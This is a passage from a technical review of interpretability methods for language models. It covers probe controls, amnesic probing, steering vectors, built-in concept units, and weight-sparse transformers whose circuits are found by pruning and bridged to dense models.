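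*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these random labels never depend on context. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but keeps one label in the control task, so the best probe for that task just memorises each word's label. Later studies have adapted the control to other shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying a hidden state into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes beat their controls.

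Selectivity concerns only what a probe can extract. The unused question marker in the verb example would pass the test easily.

Besides the models that encoded tense without needing it, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect c well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task. With smaller hidden states, the networks did the task equally well, but c was harder to detect. A small built-in code might likewise hold fewer unused properties than a wide hidden state, though these networks had no such codes.

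Experiments like these show that a network did not need a property during training, but the finished network might still use it. For example, a model trained only on past-tense sentences might still respond differently to a present-tense one. Finding out whether it does requires an intervention.

### Removing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) remove a property from a model's hidden state and measure how much worse the model becomes at its own task. They train a linear classifier to detect the property, delete the directions it relies on, and train another on what remains. They repeat this until the classifier does no better than always giving the most common answer.

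The test has two controls. The first deletes the same number of random directions, because any large deletion can harm a model. The second gives the model the correct labels for the missing property and retrains its output layer. If performance recovers, the property accounts for most of the damage.

The table shows results for the last layer of BERT, a model that predicts words from the text before and after them. The input included the word BERT had to predict, which is why its original accuracy was about 94%.

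| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probe accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model used a property. A probe detected phrase starts more accurately than grammatical relations, but removing the information about phrase starts did not harm the model's performance. Across six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was close to zero.

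That result applies to the last layer, and earlier layers may already have used phrase boundaries. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, removing information about phrase boundaries from some middle layers did lower accuracy. The method removes only information that a linear classifier can find, and later layers can sometimes reconstruct the property from what is left.

The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence because the procedure deleted up to 738 directions from a hidden state with 768 entries, which would badly damage almost any model. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that removing grammatical relations lowered word prediction accuracy to 8.7%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 4.7%. The test counts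 a property as used only if removing it does more damage than removing random directions, so this result is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average state and the average of the others. Removing only these 41 directions lowered accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for 41 random directions. LEACE, another targeted method, lowered it to 86.8%. Both results support the claim that BERT uses grammatical relations. But the estimated drop in accuracy ranges from about 7 to 85 percentage points depending on the removal method, so amnesic probing is better for showing that a property matters than for measuring how much it matters.

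### Decoding a relation and naming it

*Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) compared several of these tests on the same eight frozen language models. The models were given text descriptions of technical drawings, which listed each line or circle with its coordinates. A linear probe had to identify which of eight relations, such as "parallel", "tangent" or no relation, held between two shapes. In the forced-choice test, the model itself had to complete a line with the name of the relation.

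They scored both tests by macro-F1, which averages performance over the eight relations. Guessing gives about 0.125. The probes scored 0.683 to 0.725 and the models 0.028 to 0.344. Mistral-7B gave the same answer for 99.8% of pairs. The table shows the three models the team studied further. Its fourth column corrects the forced-choice scores for each model's general preference for certain labels. Its last column gives results after finetuning on 400 labelled pairs.

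| Model | Probe | Forced choice | With label correction | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.691 | 0.089 | 0.259 | 0.637 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.716 | 0.141 | 0.265 | 0.680 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.716 | 0.129 | 0.239 | 0.699 |

The probe may partly compute the relation itself, since the relation follows from the coordinates. Decision trees trained on the raw numbers scored 0.697. But a linear classifier scored only 0.372 on them, and probes on untrained versions of the models scored 0.475 to 0.546. Pretraining therefore makes the relation easier to read.

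The team tested influence by adding noise to one shape's tokens, keeping the cases in which this changed the probe's answer, and restoring the original state at a single layer. Restoring layer 4 brought back the probe's original answer in 75% to 84% of cases. This shows that information about the shape reaches the layer the probe reads, but not that the model's output depends on it, because the test scored only the probe's answer.

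The team tested the effect on the output by adding the average difference between "parallel" pairs and unrelated pairs to the hidden states. At the greatest strength, this steering changed 0% to 7.0% of answers to "parallel", compared with 0.5% to 8.2% for random directions. Finetuning worked much better, but it may have taught the models to compute the relation differently, so it does not show what the frozen models did.

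The comparison between probe and model is also uneven, because the probe learned from thousands of labelled pairs while the forced-choice test gave the model none. A model might use parallelism to predict the next coordinates in a drawing without being able to name it. Liang and colleagues have good evidence that being able to decode a relation from a model does not predict whether the model can report it, but their tests do not show whether the model uses the relation for something else.

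Similarly, a reader's failure does not prove that information is unused. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B as it reasoned about moves through a maze. At one layer, a linear probe predicted with 80% accuracy which move the model would make if its reasoning were stopped at that point. Another reader, which estimates the words a hidden state makes more likely, was right 27% of the time, barely better than guessing among four moves. The state could still affect the move through later steps that this reader does not capture. Dimofte and colleagues make no causal claim from either score.

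### Readable early in training

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examines when a readable direction starts to affect a model's answers. It uses six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. The models range from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and the study covers eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000 on four kinds of task.

By step 1,000, linear probes identified the target property almost perfectly at every model size, with an AUROC (the chance of scoring a positive example above a negative one) of at least 0.990. The models' own answers took much longer to improve. The AUROC of the largest model's answer scores rose from 0.524 to 0.909 over training.

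Xun then added the probe's direction to the hidden state and compared the change in the answer score with the effects of random directions. In 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training step, the effect was within the normal range for random directions. Four of the other five effects were negative, and all four occurred by step 2,000. The only positive one occurred in the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000 and disappeared by the next checkpoint. About two of the 48 results would fall outside that range by chance.

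Xun's tests were inconclusive for both main preregistered hypotheses, which concerned whether the onset depended on model size and whether the measures developed steadily over training. The representations never became reliably causal along these directions, despite the subtitle's claim that they become readable "before they become causal".

There are several possible reasons for this. The probes had no control task or untrained-model baseline, so their near-perfect scores at step 1,000 may partly reflect words in the prompt. The largest steering effect was 0.016, below the typical size of random effects in the two largest models (0.029 and 0.033), so the test could have missed small effects in those models. The steering direction may also have been wrong, since Emneby, Yocum and Allen found that the direction that best decodes a property can be a poor one for changing it. The results are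 a strong warning against using a probe's accuracy to predict whether steering along its direction will work, but they are weaker evidence that the models ignored the property.

### The case for causal support

Defenders of post-hoc methods can accept all of this and reply that researchers can intervene on frozen models too. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes steering as one of the most direct ways to distinguish a feature that causes behaviour from one that merely accompanies it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding a direction changed a model's honesty or its tendency to refuse requests, without changing its weights. It also notes that how well steering works varies considerably between concepts, datasets and layers.

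Some post-hoc findings already have causal support of this kind, including the penalised probe for year of birth in Llama-2, the SAE feature swaps in Gemma and the targeted removals in BERT.

### Why steering is weaker than normal use

Successful steering shows that a direction can change the output. It does not show that the model relies on that direction when nobody intervenes.

One reason is that many directions can have the same effect. If later layers use only the first entry of a state, adding (1, 0) or (1, 5) changes the output in the same way, even though most of the second vector has no effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves a general version of this for small edits. It also reports tests of five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in two models. Adding a random perpendicular direction to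 a steering vector made little difference to the measured trait.

In one comparison, two vectors for sentiment pointed in nearly opposite directions but gave similar scores. This could mean that very different vectors work equally well, or that neither had much effect. Two similar steered outputs are informative only if both differ clearly from the unsteered output. The mathematical argument does not depend on this experiment.

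Steering can also change a model's output through something that usually accompanies the concept, rather than through the concept itself. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined SAE features that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of these features became active when they inserted a few words associated with the features into text that contained no reasoning. Amplifying a feature for "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often and change its style, even if the feature plays no part in reasoning.

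*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that a large push may also create hidden states that later layers never received in training. The model's response to such states may reveal little about how it processes ordinary text.

Even swapping in natural values can exaggerate a direction's role. Suppose an output equals a − b, and the state (a, b) is (0, 0) on one input and (3, 2) on another. Replacing the whole first state with the second raises the output by 1. Replacing only a raises it by 3, because b stays at 0 and doesn't cancel most of a's effect as it normally would. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that this happens often when researchers train a direction to have as large an effect as possible. In a small Qwen model reading film reviews, swapping the value along a trained direction just before the output moved the answer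 three times as far as swapping the whole state. Training the direction to match the effect of the whole swap removed most of the excess.

Inside the network, trained directions also changed outputs at places where swapping the whole state had no significant effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore recommend reporting the effect of the whole-state swap next to any learned effect. Their experiments swap values between runs and do not add steering vectors, so trained directions may not exceed the whole-state effect by the same amount in steering. Directions found by subtracting class averages should also be less likely to exceed it, since they are not trained to have a large effect.

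### Built-in units that the model bypasses

A built-in unit lies on the path to the output, but the model may still give it little weight. Suppose a model computes the score of the word "goal" as

score = 0.1s + r

where s is a "sports" concept and r is the contribution of the residual channel. In passages about sports, s is 1 and r is 2, and in other passages both are 0. The concept detects sports perfectly, and removing it lowers the score by exactly the 0.1 that its weight predicts. But of the 2.1 points by which sports passages raise the score, 2 come through the residual.

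Steering the model by setting s to 21 in a passage about cooking raises the score by 2.1, as much as a real sports passage would. A researcher might therefore conclude that the concept controls the word, although it normally supplies less than 5% of that increase. A model with no residual channel can also bypass a concept, by storing the same information in other concepts and giving the first one a weight near zero.

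Sun and colleagues' text generator shows that this can happen. Without the adversary, its concept layer detected classes accurately but was much less reliable for steering. Guide Labs found that Steerling-8B can do several benchmark tasks without its residual, which suggests that the concepts together are often enough for those tasks. But most of the concepts have no labels, so this result does not show that the model relies on any particular named concept.

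The code swaps in the state-machine model are the best evidence that a model uses its built-in codes. They are better evidence than amplifying a code beyond its usual range, because the swaps used codes the model had produced on real inputs.

### The same interventions for both

A fair test of reliance would start with pairs of passages that differ in one property, such as two match reports and recipes of similar length and style. Researchers would choose an output in advance, such as the score of "goal", and measure how much it changes between the two passages. They would then swap the unit's value from one run into the other and calculate

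share = change from swapping the unit / change from swapping the whole input

In the "goal" example, the share is 0.1 / 2.1, or about 5%. The unit is the value along a probe's direction or the strength of an SAE feature in a frozen model, and a concept's activation or a code in a built-in model.

| Intervention | Frozen model | Built-in units | Result that would indicate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
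| Swap the unit alone | Keep the rest of the hidden state, including what the SAE fails to reconstruct | Keep the other units and the residual | The output makes a large part of its usual change |
| Swap everything else | Keep only the value along the chosen direction | Keep only the chosen unit | The output makes less than its usual change |
| Remove the unit's variation | Set the value to its average | Set the activation to its average, or use a typical code | The task suffers more than after a random edit of similar size |

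The most direct test for a bypass is to swap everything except the concept. In the "goal" example, this changes the score by 2, or 95% of the usual change, even though the "sports" concept keeps its old value. The swap has to cover every route to the output. In a transformer, swapping the state at one token is often not enough, because later layers also use the other tokens' states. Swapping every token's state at one layer solves this if the two passages have the same number of tokens.

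Researchers should also run each swap in both directions, because a model may store the same information in two places. Suppose the score is now the larger of s and r, and both are 1 in sports passages and 0 elsewhere. Setting s to 0 in a sports passage leaves the score at 1, because r is still 1. Setting s to 1 in a recipe raises the score from 0 to 1. Either test alone would be misleading, but together they show that setting s to 1 is sufficient for a score of 1 but not necessary.

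A high share does not prove the unit's label is right. If a "sports" activation also carries information about writing style, the swap will transfer both topic and style. Repeating the swap on pairs that differ only in style would reveal this. For a frozen model, researchers should choose the direction on separate examples and avoid training it to maximise the effect they later report.

The shares for a built-in concept and a post-hoc direction could be compared if both were measured on the same passages and outputs. Suppose the "sports" concept in a built-in model had a share of 5% and a direction in a matched ordinary model had a share of 60%. The post-hoc direction would then better explain how its model predicts "goal", even though only the built-in concept was designed to be on the path to the output.

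## Whether a model trained to be readable explains an ordinary one

Most people use ordinary language models, so findings about a specially trained model are more useful if they also apply to ordinary ones. The main test of this is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025), which trained transformers in which almost all the weights are zero.

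The readable units in these models come from sparse connections rather than discrete codes. In an ordinary transformer, a feedforward neuron reads every entry of the hidden state and writes to every entry. In a weight-sparse transformer, it reads and writes to only a few, though its activation can still take any value. The hope is that having so few connections will keep the model from spreading one concept over many units. The Sparse Transformer of Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina limits how many neurons are active on each token, whereas OpenAI's models mainly limit which units are connected.

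### Training with few connections

After every training step, the team keeps the weights largest in magnitude in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix may keep two weights and a step produces 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the last two become zero. The optimiser still calculates updates for the zeroed weights, so one of them can return if an update makes it larger than a surviving weight. Training starts with all weights in use, and the number allowed then falls, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

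Most of the models have eight layers and hidden states with 2,048 entries, and were trained on Python code written by other language models. They also have one dense part, a table that scores how strongly each token tends to follow another, so that the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one, it must choose whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

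For each task, they searched for a circuit, a small part of the model that can do the task alone. Its nodes are single neurons, attention channels, and entries that a layer reads from or writes to the hidden state. Its edges are the nonzero weights between them. The search, called pruning, gives each node an on/off switch. A node that is off stays at its average value over the training text. The switches are trained to minimise

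task loss + c × number of nodes left on

where c sets the price of a node. Because a switch has no useful gradient, the team used an approximation similar to the straight-through estimator in codebook models. They then adjusted the number of nodes to reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

The circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with mostly nonzero weights) that predicted text equally well. Turning off only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task. Making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions, while making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions. Training on more text generally improved predictions but made the circuits larger.

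### How the model closes a string

The clearest circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes strings. In the first feedforward step, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening quotation mark, so it detects where a string begins. A second neuron is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the second.

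Suppose the detector gives the opening mark an attention score of 5 and each of 19 other tokens a score of 0. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the opening mark receives e⁵ / (e⁵ + 19), or about 89% of the attention. If the second neuron is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head passes on about +0.89 or −0.89, and the sign determines which mark the model writes.

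The four main parts of this circuit have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. That makes it plausible that someone could find the mechanism by inspecting the weights, without choosing the task first. But this is a favourable example. The team chose three tasks because their circuits looked simple, and spent about a day examining each. The parts they describe have 100 edges to the rest of the network in the circuit that tracks a variable's type, and 283 in the one that counts brackets. Some nodes in the string circuit also respond to other things in the training text.

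### A replication that questions the circuits

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on short English stories. The first task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she". The second used two names, as in "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", where the right answer is "her". The third was to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on the first two tasks. On the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked easy to interpret.

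Drori then checked whether these circuits matched what the models did before pruning, and found four problems.

The first test used a nonsense task, in which the model should predict "when" after a female name and "is" after a male name. The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. Drori cites earlier work in which switching off parts of a network with random weights was enough to make it perform vision tasks, so pruning can create an ability as well as locate one.

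In the pronoun task, an attention head in the original model attended mainly to the name. After pruning, it attended equally to every token and still worked, because the only values left to copy were strong on names and weak everywhere else. The pruned circuit therefore left out a step that the original model relied on.

Some nodes also changed meaning. In the pruned model, one node was negative on questions and near zero on other sentences, but in the original model its value at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question.

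The last test ran the pruned circuits on new prompts. In the two-name task, Drori pruned only on prompts whose two people had opposite genders. A circuit could then succeed by matching the first name's gender, which is correct, or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The original model was right on 81% of prompts with two people of the same gender, so it cannot have relied on the second rule. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer on same-gender prompts.

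A small example shows how this can happen. Let the score of "him" minus the score of "her" be

score = g + n − m

where g is +1 if the first name is male and −1 if it is female. Both n and m are +1 if the second name is female and −1 if it is male. In the full model, n and m cancel, so the answer depends only on the first name. But when the two genders always differ, n equals g, so a circuit that keeps only n and sets the others to their average of zero gets every answer right. Removing n alone leaves g − m, which is zero on all of these prompts, so the model can no longer choose. The node n is then both sufficient and necessary for the task, although the full model's answer never depends on the second name. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers often call a circuit faithful if it passes those two tests.

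One commenter on Drori's post, who works on splitting a model's weights into components, suspected this kind of cancellation and proposed letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to switch off. A circuit would then pass only if it worked no matter which of those nodes were off.

Drori found another way that pruning can make a circuit look too small. Before producing its output, the model divides the hidden state by a measure of its size. Pruning shrinks the state, so the few contributions that remain have a larger effect on the output. For example, a contribution of 1 becomes 0.1 in a state of size 10 but 0.5 in a state of size 2. Keeping the divisor at its original value gave much larger circuits. This change improved performance on same-gender prompts in a larger model but worsened it in a smaller one.

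### A faulty search or a faulty model

Drori's results show a fault in the pruning method. As Drori also says, they don't show that weight-sparse training failed, because the same sparse model could contain a simple and correct circuit that the search missed. Better pruning could fix that without retraining, but no search would help if the model itself combined unrelated concepts in each unit.

The results may also apply less strongly to OpenAI's circuits because Drori set discarded nodes to zero instead of to their averages. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, though another commenter had generally found the opposite in similar experiments. Drori later suggested that averages might have given more faithful circuits, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues accept that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces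 supposedly irrelevant values with ones from other inputs.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) studies individual weights without pruning the model. It covers one of OpenAI's models, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and the dense model Pythia-70m. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set one feedforward weight at a time to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most across ordinary text, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules for when that weight matters. A rule might be "the token is 'import' or 'from'".

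To test a rule, they kept the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units. If keeping it only where the rule applies raises the loss by 1, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If keeping it only in the other places raises the loss by 8, those places account for 20%. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8, so it passes the threshold of 0.75. A rule that applies to more than half of all tokens fails automatically.

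The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights with a rule that passed. In the last column, a rule passed only if its average over ten new samples of text was reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

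The ICML 2026 abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. These figures are in line with the less strict test on one new sample.

These results, which include one of Drori's models, support weight-sparse training independently of the pruning method. They also cover a weight in the string circuit that discourages the model from closing a string too early. Rules that used only the current token scored at best −0.98, while a rule that could use up to eight previous tokens scored 0.83. The weight therefore has a describable role in ordinary code as well as in the test prompts.

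However, 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model failed the strictest test. Some of those weights may have a clear role that a rule about nearby tokens cannot express. Even a rule that passes the test describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

Single weights are a poor unit for analysing dense models, which spread their computation over so many weights that removing one usually changes very little. Other units may work better. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the feedforward neurons of ordinary models give as sparse a description as SAE features, and they trace circuits through those neurons.

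### A weakness that dense models share

Researchers can also test a circuit by using it to predict mistakes the complete model will make. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this for the task of closing a list with one bracket, or two if the list is nested. In their account, the model marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

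For example, one opening bracket among ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, and two give 0.2, so a cut-off of 0.15 separates a flat list from a nested one. But if the nested list continues to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should write one bracket instead of two. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list should raise the average and make the model write two brackets instead of one.

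Both attacks worked on the sparse model. Long lists caused errors even without pruning, and the errors closely followed the value of the hidden-state entry that holds the average. This match is better evidence for the circuit than its small size is, because the circuit was not selected to predict these errors.

The team then found that long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Studying the sparse model had therefore helped them find a weakness in ordinary models, which is useful even if the two kinds of model fail for different reasons.

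It does not show that the dense models average their brackets. A dense model might instead locate the opening brackets, and do so less reliably in a long list. Long nested lists may also be rare in the training text. Sparse and dense models tend to have high losses on the same tokens, and their losses correlate about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different seeds. We should therefore expect some shared mistakes whatever the mechanism.

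The comment attack could help separate these explanations, since a stray bracket should be more misleading to a model that averages than to one that finds the brackets belonging to the list. A more direct test would be to look for a value in the dense model that falls as the list grows, then restore it to its level in a short list. If the model went back to writing two brackets, that would be good evidence of a shared mechanism.

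### Bridges to an existing model

Leo Gao, the first author of the OpenAI study, writes in a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, that having to pretrain a new model is a downside of the method. The team therefore also tried training a sparse model to match an existing dense one.

They connect the two models with bridges before every attention and feedforward step. At point i, an encoder fᵢ turns the dense model's hidden state dᵢ into an estimate of the sparse model's state sᵢ, and a decoder gᵢ does the reverse. The decoder is linear, and the encoder is a linear map that keeps only the largest values. The first bridge loss rewards accurate translation:

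L_match = Σ [NMSE(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ)]

where NMSE is the squared error, adjusted for the scale of the states. Two further losses test whether each model can continue from the other's translated state:

L_dense→sparse = Σ KL(y, Sᵢ(fᵢ(dᵢ)))

L_sparse→dense = Σ KL(y, Dᵢ(gᵢ(sᵢ)))

Here y is the dense model's original prediction, and Sᵢ and Dᵢ run the remaining layers of the sparse and dense models. Training adds these terms to the sparse model's ordinary next-token loss. Each mixed run switches between the models only once, so the losses cover only a small share of the possible mixtures. With eight steps, there would be 256 ways to choose a model for each step.

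Bridging a sparse model to a dense one leaves the dense model unchanged, so it is a post-hoc method by the definition used for SAEs and probes. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues compare each bridge to an SAE whose features are the entries of the sparse model's hidden state. Unlike an SAE, the sparse model also has to compute each hidden state from the previous one through its own few connections.

To test the bridges, they changed one entry in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. Suppose the entry is 2 after a double quotation mark and −1 after a single one. Suppose also that the decoder maps one unit of the entry to (0.1, −0.4) in the dense model. Switching from double to single changes the entry by −3, so they add (−0.3, 1.2) to the dense state.

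In a four-layer dense model, a translated change of this kind sharply raised the probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quote. The second test edited an entry that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, as "while True" should and "return True" should not. This edit also raised the probability of a colon in the dense model, but less steeply.

These are two hand-picked entries in small models, and the team calls the results preliminary. They show that the bridge can find a direction that influences the dense model, but a probe or a difference between average states might also find one. They don't establish that the dense model computes the type of quotation mark the way the sparse model does, because the bridges match the states before and after each step, and within a step the sparse model could use different neurons or attend to different tokens.

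A stronger test would check whether a claim about the whole circuit also holds in the dense model. For instance, researchers could change the sparse model's quote detector, translate that change into the dense model, and check whether the dense model's attention moves away from the opening mark. They could also train a second sparse model from another seed, bridge it to the same dense model, and see whether it leads to the same explanation.

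### Cost and scale

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and use as dense models of similar ability. A concept module or the parity transformer adds far less compute.

This training is inefficient partly because of how GPUs work. They do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply whole blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros don't let those units skip a block. On an H100, a common AI chip, these units are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip. The training rule also adds computation, because any zeroed weight may become nonzero again and the optimiser must still compute an update for every weight.

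Gao, Rajaram and colleagues therefore consider it unlikely that anyone will train a leading model this way. They had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the ICML 2026 abstract of the same study still lists this as a challenge. They suggest either building readable models up to the ability of GPT-3 to study, or bridging a sparse model to a leading one on a narrow but important topic such as deception.

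Research on efficiency has reduced the computation that some kinds of sparsity require. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that, with limited training text, sparse models can match the accuracy of dense ones with about 8 to 10 times fewer arithmetic operations in training. This saves time only if the hardware can skip the omitted operations, and a model sparse enough to save computation may still have circuits that people can't follow.

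Others have tried to obtain sparse connections from a model that is already trained. *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes a replacement model whose features have a limited number of fixed connections. The replacement takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it does not explain them. Goodfire's *interpreting lm parameters* splits the weights of an ordinary four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simpler components.

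The largest step in scale comes from Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. They approximate a weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices, A and B, by minimising the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

over input vectors h from ordinary text, with a limit on the number of nonzero entries. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few places and writes to a few. For the same accuracy, the method used less than 1% of the training text that rival methods such as transcoders needed, and its circuits had fewer connections.

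Yan and colleagues rank units by their estimated effect on a task and test the highest-ranked ones on separate examples. This method is less likely than training a switch for every node to select units that merely happen to produce the right output together. But it still sets the discarded units to their average values, so a circuit could depend on removing units that normally cancel its effects.

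They applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B but replaced only one of its feedforward matrices. The resulting circuits therefore describe the units within that matrix, while the rest of the model's computation stays dense. In GPT-2 small, the only model where they replaced all the attention and feedforward matrices, they had to finetune the nonzero values because the errors accumulated.
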